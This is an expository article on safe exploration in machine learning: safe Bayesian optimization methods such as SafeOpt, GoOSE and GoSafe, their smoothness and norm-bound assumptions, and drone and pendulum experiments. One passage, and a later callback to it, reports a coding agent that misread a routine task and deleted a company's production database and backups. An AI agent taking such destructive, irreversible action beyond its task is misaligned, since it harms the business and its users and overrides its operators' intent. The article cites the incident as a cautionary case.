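# Building prior knowledge about unsafe regions into constrained learning

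## What a learner must know before it can avoid an unsafe region

Safe exploration, a branch of machine learning and control engineering, studies how a system can improve by trial without ever making certain mistakes. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) addresses a typical case. Patients recovering from spinal cord injuries can receive electrical stimulation through electrodes implanted along the spine. Some stimulation patterns help and some hurt, and nobody knows in advance which is best for a given patient. A program can propose a pattern, measure the response and propose a better one, but it must not discover that a pattern is painful by trying it.

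*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) distinguishes safety constraints of this sort from the ordinary constraints of engineering design, which it calls feasibility constraints. A design that violates a feasibility constraint is useless, but testing it has no serious consequences. Testing an unsafe design breaks the equipment or injures someone. The paper's definition of a safe optimization problem therefore limits how many failures are permitted, and in much of the work it surveys the limit is zero.

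### Learning by making mistakes

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, the program usually begins by acting more or less at random. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes the classical learner as accepting any short-term loss for long-term gain. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) states that a program exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

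Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that learning theory usually assumes a learner can recover from its errors. Formal results mostly bound the learner's regret, which is the gap between the reward it received and the reward a good policy would have received. The usual aim is for average regret per step to shrink toward zero, and a learner can meet that aim after any number of serious errors if it has time to make up for them. To guarantee this, theorists assume that actions have no lasting effect, that the environment resets after every episode, or that the learner can always return to an earlier state, but none of these assumptions holds for a drone that has flown into a building.

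Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that sees one input per round and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a fixed policy whose reward is at most 1 and may be arbitrarily negative. They prove that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, there is a reward function under which any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms for such problems do this because they begin by trying every option at least once.

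Software errors can also be irreparable, or nearly so. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent was not exploring to learn, but a learner would need to know in advance that such a deletion is bad, because nobody would let it find out by experiment.

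### Why data alone cannot settle the next trial

Suppose a function g gives the safety of every possible input, and an input is safe when its value under g is at least some threshold h. The learner has tried inputs x₁ to xₙ, all of them safe, and is now considering a new input x. Let g′ be a function that equals g everywhere except at x, where it is below h. The measurements so far have the same probability under both functions, because g and g′ agree at every input tried. Any rule that declares x safe from those measurements would therefore also do so if g′ were the true function, and would be wrong. Further trials at other inputs don't help, since g and g′ agree there too. Only a trial at x can distinguish them, but the learner needs to know whether x is safe before trying it.

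Machine learning routinely predicts unseen cases, but the usual statistical guarantees also depend on a belief that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. These guarantees bound an error rate over many cases. They don't establish whether a particular input x is safe, and the learner picked x because it was new.

To exclude g′ before the trial, someone has to assume that functions like g′ do not occur. This assumption is a structural prior, a belief about the shape of the unsafe region, or about how a system moves toward it, that is held before any data are collected. Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions, and they make two. The first is a safe seed, one or more inputs known to be safe before learning starts, which the learner needs as a starting point. The second is a regularity assumption, which lets the algorithm infer the safety of inputs outside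 the seed. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) similarly note in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that without prior knowledge, even the learner's first step cannot be guaranteed safe.

A true prior may still be too weak to be useful. Liaw and Plaut prove this with two reward functions that a learner cannot tell apart. Both change at a limited rate L, and both give a reward of 1 for committing at the one familiar input, the origin. One function stays at 1 everywhere, while the other falls by L for each unit of distance from the origin. Suppose every input over T rounds lies at distance T from the origin, and a fair coin decides which function is real. A learner that ever commits has an expected regret of at least (LT − 1)/2, because the falling function is real with probability one half. A learner that never commits loses T/2 on average, because the constant function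 is real with probability one half. Both losses grow linearly with T, so no algorithm does well. The learner's prior knowledge about smoothness and the origin is correct, but the inputs are too far away for it to help. Always abstaining is safe here but useless, which is a recurring problem with cautious methods.

A learner that can ask for help still needs prior assumptions. Plaut and colleagues give the learner a mentor who shows the right action on request, but they also assume local generalization, meaning that what the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. They show that even under this assumption, an algorithm must in the worst case either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their positive result also requires the mentor's behavior to come from a class of policies that is learnable in the ordinary, risk-free sense. Practice in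 a harmless setting requires prior knowledge too. Roderick and colleagues use the example of a tightrope walker who trains on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The training helps only if the walker already knows that the high rope will respond as the low one does. Their algorithm receives this knowledge as an input, a bound on how much the dynamics of two situations can differ.

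Relying on a prior can keep a learner from finding the best option, even when nothing goes wrong. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that refuses any action whose expected risk, by its current beliefs, exceeds a fixed limit. Some of the refused actions may be the best ones available, and by design the agent will then never test them. Sui and colleagues make the same concession by having their algorithm seek the best input it can reach from the safe seed through inputs it has certified, which may be much worse than the best input overall.

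### Failure sets, safe sets and a braking car

Control engineers describe a system by its state, the quantities that matter for predicting what it will do next. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, such as a collision. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) stresses that some states outside the failure set are also unsafe. A drone that has hit nothing, for example, is still unsafe if it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. In control, a safe set contains no failure states, and the system can stay inside it forever by choosing suitable actions. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls the largest such set the viability kernel. Once a system leaves it, the system fails within finite time whatever it does.

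A car approaching a wall illustrates the difference. Its state consists of its distance to the wall, d, in meters and its speed, v, in meters per second. The driver can accelerate or brake, with a maximum deceleration of a = 8 m/s², but cannot steer. The failure set contains every state with d < 0, where the front of the car has passed the wall's position. A car at speed v needs at least v²/(2a) meters to stop, which is 25 meters at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 6.25 meters at 10 m/s.

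A car doing 20 m/s at a distance of 20 meters is therefore outside the failure set and outside every safe set. If the driver brakes fully, the car still reaches the wall about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 9 m/s. A learner that drives from 100 meters to 21 meters at a steady 20 m/s records "no collision" at every instant, even though a crash has been unavoidable for the last four meters. Roderick and colleagues call this delayed danger. Because of it, a rule such as "never take an action that causes a crash right now" does not prevent the crash.

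It is easy to find some safe set but hard to find one large enough for the system to do its job. A parked car, for example, is already in a safe set. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

In safe Bayesian optimization, the family of methods to which the spinal stimulation work belongs, "safe set" instead means the inputs that the algorithm has certified as safe so far. This set grows as data come in, unlike the control engineer's largest safe set, which is a property of the system and doesn't grow with more data.

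A safety filter uses a safe set to check each proposed action and replaces the action only when it would make failure unavoidable. The proposals can come from a human, a hand-built controller or a program that is still learning. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter exists in principle. It allows every action that keeps the next state inside the largest safe set and overrides the others. For the braking car, it would not intervene until the last moment when full braking is still enough. Real filters approximate this. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) proposes one that samples possible future action sequences at every time step and overrides the proposed action only when a safe future is unlikely to exist.

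### Every step or on average, always or with probability 1 − δ

Two systems can both satisfy "a safety constraint" and behave very differently, because the constraint may limit an average. The constrained Markov decision process, a common formulation in reinforcement learning, assigns a cost to unsafe events and requires the expected total cost to stay under a limit. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in 200 has an expected cost of 0.005 and satisfies the constraint.

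*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out stricter versions, including an instantaneous constraint that the agent must satisfy at every time step, even during training. Researchers use it for planetary rovers and health care. There are also formulations in between. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one in which the total cost must stay under the limit with probability 1, so low-cost runs cannot offset runs that exceed it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the whole trajectory to stay in a given set of states with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ chosen by the designer. They note that a suitably chosen cost limit can imply this condition, but that the two are not equivalent. They also observe that the usual algorithms for constrained learning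 do not in general satisfy the constraint while they are still learning.

Guarantees also differ in how firmly they hold. A robust guarantee covers every disturbance within a stated bound, such as every gust of wind up to a given speed. A probabilistic guarantee allows failure with probability δ, and Hsu and colleagues point out that this can happen even when every modeling assumption is correct. They find that risk acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, where the worst events are rare and a statistical assessment easily misses them.

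A high probability of safety at each step does not guarantee a high probability of safety over a whole run. If each step is independently safe with probability 0.999, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability of only about 0.37, and a long enough run is almost certain to include an unsafe step. Roderick and colleagues therefore require a bound for the entire run, as Sui and colleagues do for all rounds of their algorithm together.

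Neither kind of guarantee covers the chance that the prior is false. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) states this explicitly for the smoothness-based methods. The unknown function is fixed, and the probability refers only to the process that generates the data, such as measurement noise. If the function is as smooth as the designer assumed, a δ of 0.05 means that over many repeats of the experiment with fresh noise, at most one run in twenty would break the guarantee. If the function is less smooth than assumed, that bound no longer applies. Likewise, a robust guarantee no longer applies if a gust is stronger than the stated bound.

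### Three beliefs about where danger lies

The weakest assumption is that safety changes smoothly. If one stimulation pattern is comfortable by a wide margin, a slightly different pattern is probably comfortable too, so the learner can work outward from the safe seed in small steps. Safe Bayesian optimization relies on this assumption, usually with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every input. The designer needs a sense of how abruptly safety can change, but doesn't need to know why some inputs are dangerous. The original method also assumes that no trial affects the next, so delayed danger, as with the braking car, does not arise in its setting.

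To use a control barrier function, a designer must specify a region that excludes every failure and assert that, wherever the system reaches the boundary, some available action will keep it inside. If the boundary were one meter from a wall, a car reaching it at highway speed could not brake in time. The region need not be the largest safe set, and a cautious designer may choose a much smaller one. Massiani and colleagues describe finding a region that the system can stay inside as very challenging in practice.

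In reachability analysis, the designer states which outcomes count as failure and supplies a model of how the system moves. A computer then works backward from the failures to find every state from which they are unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest safe set, up to numerical error. This requires a strong belief about the system, because the model covers its motion everywhere and under every action. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues make clear in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that barrier functions also need a model of the motion, and they count building and verifying such models among the most time-consuming parts of the work. A car's model is a simple physics equation, but a software agent's would have to include how other companies' systems respond to commands. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports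 that in the PocketOS case, the cloud provider's interface wiped the backups once the main database was gone.

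## Safe Bayesian optimization: believing that safety changes smoothly

Bayesian optimization looks for the best input to an unknown function when measurements are slow or expensive. A program fits a statistical model to its measurements so far, uses the model to choose the next input, and repeats. The input might be a stimulation pattern or the settings of a drone's flight controller. In the safe version, the program may try only inputs where the function's value is at least a threshold h. Sui and colleagues designed SafeOpt for this version, and most later methods modify it. In SafeOpt's original setting, a single function f measures both how good and how safe an input is, and every trial at x returns f(x) plus noise.

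### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, the values f(x) at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The designer specifies the process with a mean function, usually zero everywhere, and a covariance function, or kernel, k(x, x′), which sets how closely the values at x and x′ vary together.

Suppose the program has measured y₁ to yₜ at inputs x₁ to xₜ, and the designer puts the variance of the noise at λ. The updated distribution is again a Gaussian process, with this mean and variance at any input x:

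μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here yₜ is the list of measurements, kₜ(x) lists the covariances between x and each tested input, Kₜ is the matrix of covariances among the tested inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, usually with the most weight on those taken at inputs with high covariance with x. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x) and falls as the program tests inputs related to x.

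For example, take the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), and a single measurement of 1 at x = 0 with noise variance 0.01. At x = 0 the model's estimate is 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.10. At x = 0.5 the estimate is 0.87 and the standard deviation is 0.48. At x = 3 they are 0.01 and 1.00, almost exactly the designer's prior belief. The variance depends on where the measurements were taken but not on their values, so with a fixed kernel, a very surprising measurement reduces the standard deviation exactly as much as an expected one at the same location.

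### The kernel and the RKHS norm

The model generalizes from tested to untested inputs entirely through the kernel, so choosing a kernel amounts to stating a belief about the function. For a drone, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, used a Matérn kernel, which suits functions with fewer derivatives than the extremely smooth ones that the squared exponential kernel describes. The kernel's prior variance sets how large the function's values are likely to be, and its length scale for each input sets how far that input must move before the value can change much. The ratio of the prior standard deviation to the length scale determines how steep the function is likely to be.

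Ordinary applications of Gaussian processes fit these numbers to the data. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed them before the first flight, because the program uses the model to choose its data, and a model refitted to such data may produce intervals that miss the true function. They recommend erring toward short length scales, which make the program slower but keep it safe.

A safety guarantee needs a firmer statement than "the function is probably smooth". Each kernel has an associated family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the others are limits of such sums. With the squared exponential kernel, each term is a smooth bump of height αᵢ centered at xᵢ. Fiedler and colleagues give the inner product from which the RKHS norm of such a sum follows:

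‖f‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) )

The norm measures how large a function is and how steeply it changes relative to the kernel's length scale. A single kernel bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. With the kernel from the example, whose length scale is 1, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 1 has a norm of at least 2.25. If it falls as far over a distance of 0.1, the norm is at least 20, because the drop requires two bumps with heights of about 200 and −200 that nearly cancel.

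The designer has to supply a number B and assert that ‖f‖ ≤ B. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, use the fact that this bound also limits how fast the function can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B · √( k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′) )

In the example, the square root is about 0.1 for two inputs that are 0.1 apart, so a function with a norm of 2 can change by at most 0.2 between them. This excludes functions like the earlier g′, which drops suddenly at a single untried input. The exclusion depends on the value of B. Sui and colleagues observe that on a finite set of inputs, with a flexible enough kernel, every function has a finite norm, so assuming only that the norm is finite would exclude nothing. Knowing B in practice is a separate and serious difficulty.

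### How SafeOpt chooses its trials

SafeOpt works on a finite list of candidate inputs, such as a grid. Besides the kernel, the designer gives it the threshold h, a safe seed, and a Lipschitz constant L, the most that f can change per unit of distance.

SafeOpt begins each round by computing a confidence interval for every candidate, μ(x) ± β·σ(x), where β is a multiplier derived in the next part of this section. It then intersects the new interval with all the earlier ones for the same input, so the lower bound ℓ(x) and upper bound u(x) can only tighten. For inputs in the seed, the lower bound starts at h because the designer has vouched for their safety.

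SafeOpt then updates its safe set. It certifies a candidate x′ if some input x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two. Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 2, and a tested input at x = 0 has a lower bound of 0.9. The function can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it cannot drop below 0 within a distance of 0.9/2 = 0.45. SafeOpt certifies every candidate between −0.45 and 0.45 without trying any of them. It might next test the input at 0.45. If the lower bound there rises to 0.6, the certified range grows by 0.3, to 0.75. If the lower bound rises only to 0.1, the range grows by 0.05, to 0.50. The steps get shorter as the function approaches the threshold.

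Within the safe set, two groups of inputs are worth testing. An input is a potential maximizer if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set, because it could still be the best input. An input is a potential expander if replacing its lower bound with its upper bound in the formula above would certify at least one new candidate as safe. For instance, if the tested input at 0 has an upper bound of 1.1, further measurements there could certify candidates out to 0.55 at most, so it is a potential expander if the grid has a point between 0.45 and 0.55.

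SafeOpt picks the input in these two groups with the widest confidence interval, tries it, updates the Gaussian process and starts the next round. It can stop once every interval in both groups is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε. It then recommends the certified input with the highest lower bound.

The expanders matter because reaching a good region may require testing poor inputs first. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that also stays within the certified set but always picks the input with the highest upper bound. They drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a 50-by-50 grid and ran both methods from 100 random safe seeds on each function. After 100 rounds, SafeOpt had found better inputs on average. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it ignored low-scoring inputs at the edge of the safe set, which it needed to test to expand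 the set.

### How wide the intervals must be

SafeOpt's safety depends on β, which sets the width of its confidence intervals. If the intervals are too narrow, the true function can lie below a lower bound, and the program may certify an unsafe input. But the program certifies almost no inputs if the intervals are too wide. The intervals must also contain the true function for every candidate and every round at once, and the usual width of two standard deviations does not ensure this.

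Fiedler and colleagues derive a suitable multiplier from results in a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. With det for the determinant of a matrix, it is

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

The number R bounds the size of the noise and equals its standard deviation when the noise is normal. The determinant grows as the program collects more informative data, and δ is the permitted probability that any interval ever fails. The designer provides B, R and δ, and the program can compute the rest of the formula from the inputs it has tried.

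The single measurement of 1 at x = 0 shows how the two terms of β compare. With R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 3.26. If B is 2, β is 5.26 and the lower bound at the tested input is 0.99 − 5.26 × 0.0995, or about 0.47. If B is 10, β is 13.26 and the lower bound is −0.33, so this measurement alone would not show that the value is above a threshold of 0 even at the tested input. With B = 10, four measurements of 1 at the same place would raise the lower bound to about 0.33. The failure probability δ matters much less, since lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 increases β by only about 1. A designer can therefore choose a very small δ without slowing learning much, but a cautiously large B slows it considerably.

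Most papers use a related formula that Fiedler and colleagues also quote, βₜ = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), which applies when the λ used in the regression is large enough. Here γ, the maximum information gain, is the most that a given number of measurements could reveal about the function. The original SafeOpt paper relied on an older and much looser result with the multiplier √(2B′ + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), where B′ bounds the squared norm. With γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the intervals in round 10 extend more than 470 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which is far too wide for practical use.

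### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove their theorem under four assumptions. Every input in the seed is safe, f changes by at most L per unit of distance, its norm respects the bound, and the noise is bounded and averages to zero. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, two things are true together:

- Every input that SafeOpt ever tries has a value of at least h.
- After a finite number of rounds t*, the recommended input is within ε of the best input that SafeOpt could safely reach from the seed.

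The first part follows quickly from the intervals. If they all contain the true function, then for any newly certified x′,

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

and SafeOpt tries only certified inputs. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an adversary could even choose the function, as long as its norm stays within the bound.

The proof of the second part concerns a period in which the safe set does not grow. SafeOpt keeps testing the most uncertain maximizer or expander, so the intervals in those groups shrink. Once all the expanders' intervals are narrower than ε, either the next measurement certifies a new point as safe or the safe set already contains every reachable point.

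The reachable set is what SafeOpt could certify as safe, starting from the seed, if it could learn f to within ε at every input in its safe set. Each step adds every x for which some x′ already in the set satisfies f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h, and the steps repeat until no more inputs qualify. The theorem compares SafeOpt only with the best input in this set. On a grid with a spacing of 0.05, with h = 0, L = 2 and ε = 0.05, stepping from one grid point to the next requires a value of at least 0.15 at the first point. A stretch of inputs with values around 0.05 is safe, but it can block SafeOpt from a better region on the other side. SafeOpt also usually can't cross a gap where f drops below the threshold.

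The theorem's bound on the number of rounds is also very loose. In the notation used here, t* is the first t for which

t/(βₜ²·γₜ) ≥ C·(N + 1)/ε²

where N is the number of reachable inputs when ε is 0, and C = 8/ln(1 + 1/λ). With 100 reachable inputs, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the right side is about 17,500. Even if β stayed at 4 and γ at 5, the bound would be about 1.4 million rounds. Experiments usually find good inputs in tens or hundreds. The bound shows that SafeOpt eventually finishes, but it is no help in planning a series of trials.

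Many implementations omit the Lipschitz constant, which Berkenkamp and colleagues found hard to specify for a real system. These implementations certify an input as safe whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound at that input clears the threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee still holds if β is valid, but they no longer have a proof that the program explores everything it could safely reach.

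### Tuning a flying drone

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this simplified version on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone, with overhead cameras tracking its position. The program adjusted two numbers in the flight controller, which set how strongly the drone corrected position errors and how strongly it damped its motion. In each trial the drone had to move one meter sideways, and the program scored the following five seconds, penalizing errors and strong control inputs. A setting counted as unsafe if it performed significantly worse than the initial one, which was stable but slow. The researchers deliberately chose a permitted range that included settings certain to cause a crash.

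The researchers set both length scales to 0.05, in a range 0.7 wide, and the noise to 10% of the initial performance. They fixed β at 2, which is not a valid multiplier under the theorem. Over 30 trials the program tried no unsafe setting and found a controller that moved the drone quickly and smoothly. It began with settings close to the initial one, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best area. Choosing each trial took less than a second on an ordinary laptop.

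A second experiment on the same drone ended in a serious crash. The researchers switched to a more sophisticated controller and scored it only by how closely the drone followed its target, again using that score as the safety constraint. The score favored increasingly aggressive settings, which amplified measurement noise until the drone crashed and the researchers stopped the run. Performance had improved steadily until it collapsed, so the safety function lacked the smoothness the method requires, and the researchers had no warning from it.

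For the next attempt, they limited the drone's rotation speed to 0.5 radians per second, because fast rotation signals that a drone is starting to oscillate. This required SafeOpt-MC, an extended algorithm that models each constraint separately from performance and certifies an input as safe only if it satisfies every constraint. The program then stopped expanding the safe set before it violated either constraint. Both runs relied on the same belief in smoothness, but the second also applied it to rotation speed, which changes gradually as a drone approaches a crash.

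Kernels can also transfer knowledge between tasks. The researchers had the drone fly in a circle at 1 meter per second and then at up to 1.8, and included speed in the kernel. Including speed encodes the belief that similar settings perform similarly at similar speeds, so the slow flights made learning faster at higher speeds.

### Spending fewer trials on the boundary

SafeOpt alternates between enlarging the safe set and searching for the best input. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which separates the two. StageOpt first tests only expanders until their confidence intervals are narrow enough, then runs an ordinary optimizer inside the certified set. This helps when safety and performance have different scales or need different measurements. For instance, a clinic could ask a patient only about comfort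 during the first stage.

The researchers used StageOpt to choose spinal stimulation patterns for one tetraplegic patient, in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns, and after about 400 rounds its patterns were better than the physicians' best choice. This is encouraging, but the experiment had only one patient, and the method assumes that the patient's responses stay the same over time, although rehabilitation is supposed to change them.

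Both algorithms try to map the whole reachable set, even when the best input is far from its edge. Turchetta and colleagues avoid this with GoOSE, short for Goal Oriented Safe Exploration, which can be added to any optimizer, including one that ignores safety. GoOSE maintains two sets of inputs. It builds the pessimistic set from lower bounds, as SafeOpt does. It builds the larger optimistic set from upper bounds, and this set contains every input that might still prove safe. The optimizer proposes an input from the optimistic set. If the input is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE allows the trial. Otherwise, it tests inputs from the pessimistic set that are informative about the proposal until it can certify the proposal or rule it out. If it rules the proposal out, the optimizer proposes another.

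Suppose the optimizer proposes 2 in the earlier example, where SafeOpt had certified inputs from −0.45 to 0.45. GoOSE would explore toward 2 but not at the left edge. If the optimizer proposed 0.3, which is already certified, GoOSE would not explore. The approach extends to Markov decision processes, where it also has to check that the system can safely reach an input and return from it.

In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues change how the program picks an input. SafeOpt tests the input whose value is most uncertain, but exploration depends on learning whether other inputs are above or below the threshold. Their method treats the safety of any input z as a yes-or-no question. The uncertainty about the answer is one bit if the estimate at z lies exactly on the threshold, and about 0.015 bits if it lies three standard deviations away.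 For each pair of a certified input x and an input z, the method calculates how much a measurement at x should reduce the uncertainty about z. It then chooses the pair with the largest expected reduction and measures at x.

This method needs no Lipschitz constant and no grid. Its safety guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's, but its convergence result is weaker. Bottero and colleagues prove that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually becomes as small as desired, but they do not prove that the set will have grown to include everything a safe learner could reach.

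### Crossing to a separate safe region

None of these methods can reliably reach a safe region that unsafe inputs separate from the seed. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gets around this by monitoring the robot during each trial, so it can intervene before anything breaks, whereas SafeOpt chooses a controller setting and waits for the result.

GoSafe certifies pairs of controller settings and starting states to determine when to intervene. It first runs ordinary SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state. It then explores other starting states to find those from which a known setting keeps the robot safe. It tries uncertified settings only after that. If the robot reaches the edge of the certified states, GoSafe switches to a backup setting that is safe from there. If the trial ends without an intervention, GoSafe adds the new setting to its safe set and explores around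 it.

The guarantee again holds with probability at least 1 − δ. GoSafe also finds the best setting overall, as long as this setting never takes the robot to the edge of the states that GoSafe can certify. But the designer must make assumptions that SafeOpt does not require. The robot's motion must depend smoothly on its state, and the program must be able to observe that state and intervene in time.

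Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motorized rotating arm balances a pole upright. Over 20 rounds of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 rounds of exploring starting states, GoSafe tuned two controller gains and found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A standard method that permits violations during learning found a similar controller in 28 rounds in one run and 18 in another, but the pole fell 10 times in the first run and 7 times in the second. On a cheap pendulum, the faster method might be the better choice.

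GoSafe divides the space of states into a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removes the grid by recording every state the robot passes through during a safe trial. If a setting kept the robot safe from the start of a trial to its end, it will also keep the robot safe from any state along the way, however the robot gets there. Each safe trial therefore yields many states from which that setting can serve as a backup, without further trials. During a riskier trial, the program lets the robot continue only while it is close enough to one of these recorded states. The required closeness depends on the backup's safety margin, how quickly safety can change with the state, and how far the robot can move before the next measurement.

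Sukhija and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with a six-dimensional state, in 20 runs of 200 trials each. The method reached a separate safe region that SafeOpt could not, and came within 0.007 of the best score from an exhaustive grid search. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The few failures occurred during the ordinary SafeOpt stage in the newly found region. Sukhija and colleagues note that a larger β would have avoided these failures but slowed learning.

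## How the smoothness belief fails, and what high dimension does to it

SafeOpt's safety guarantee requires a valid β, the multiplier that sets the width of its confidence intervals. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they know of replaces the valid β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for their drone, Baumann and colleagues used 3 for GoSafe, and an early version of GoSafeOpt used 4. The safety theorem covers none of these choices. Engineers often tune such constants by trial and error, but doing so here could cause the accidents that the method is supposed to prevent.

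The older formulas give very wide intervals, which may explain the habit. The newer determinant formula gives intervals tight enough to use on a real problem, but it still requires B, the designer's bound on the RKHS norm.

### Setting the norm bound too low or too high

Fiedler and colleagues tested both problems on artificial functions of one variable with a norm of exactly 10. They first checked the intervals. For each of 100 functions, they generated 10,000 sets of noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process to each set, and drew intervals with β = 2. On average, the function fell outside its interval at one or more points in 27% of the sets. The rate varied widely from function to function.

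They then ran SafeOpt on 100 functions, 10,000 times each, with new noise in each run. They placed the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, so a substantial part of the range was unsafe. They gave the program a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's true steepest slope. Where the program computed β from B, they set the permitted failure probability δ to 1%. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, their alternative. The final score is the recommended input's margin above the threshold, as a percentage of the best input's margin.

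| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

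With B at a quarter of its true value, the average failure rate was 0.86%, below the theorem's 1% limit. But that limit applies to each function separately, and a user has only one function to optimize. On the worst function, more than 13% of runs tried an unsafe input. A developer who tested this setting on sample functions and looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

The correct B prevented every failure, but in 30% of runs the intervals were so wide that the program could not begin exploring. Doubling B raised that share to 68%. A designer who is unsure of the norm therefore cannot choose a very large B to be safe.

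The kernel can also be wrong when the norm is right. Fiedler and colleagues saw unsafe trials when they gave the program a length scale four times too long, which implies that the function changes more slowly than it does. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, warns that safety depends heavily on these settings.

### Why nobody can supply the norm

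Mathematicians have several ways to write the RKHS norm. For many kernels, it is a kind of energy that grows when the function oscillates quickly. Fiedler and colleagues went through these formulas and found none that turns an engineer's knowledge of a machine into a numerical upper bound on the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024) call the norm "impossible to reliably bound" at present from established engineering knowledge in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter paper for control engineers.

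Even someone who knows a function exactly has little feel for its RKHS norm, because the norm also depends on the kernel. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) calculate the norm of sin(2πx) between −1 and 1 under three Matérn kernels and get 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7.

Measurements don't settle the question either, because finite data in general yield only an underestimate of the norm, as Wenzel and colleagues note. A program can compute the norm of the lowest-norm curve through its data. The true function passes through the same points, so its norm is at least as large, but it may be much larger if the function changes suddenly between them. The earlier function g′ presents the same difficulty.

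In safe optimization the data are also one-sided, because the program collects them only where the function is safe. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, expect functions to be roughest in the unsafe regions. In their example, a controller setting, *a*, multiplies a machine's deviation from its target at every time step. After 100,000 steps, an initial deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if *a* = 0.9999 but grows to about 22,000 if *a* = 1.0001. Measurements at settings below 1 would show little sign of this change. Berkenkamp and colleagues' drone crashed after a similarly sudden one.

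### Using a slope limit instead

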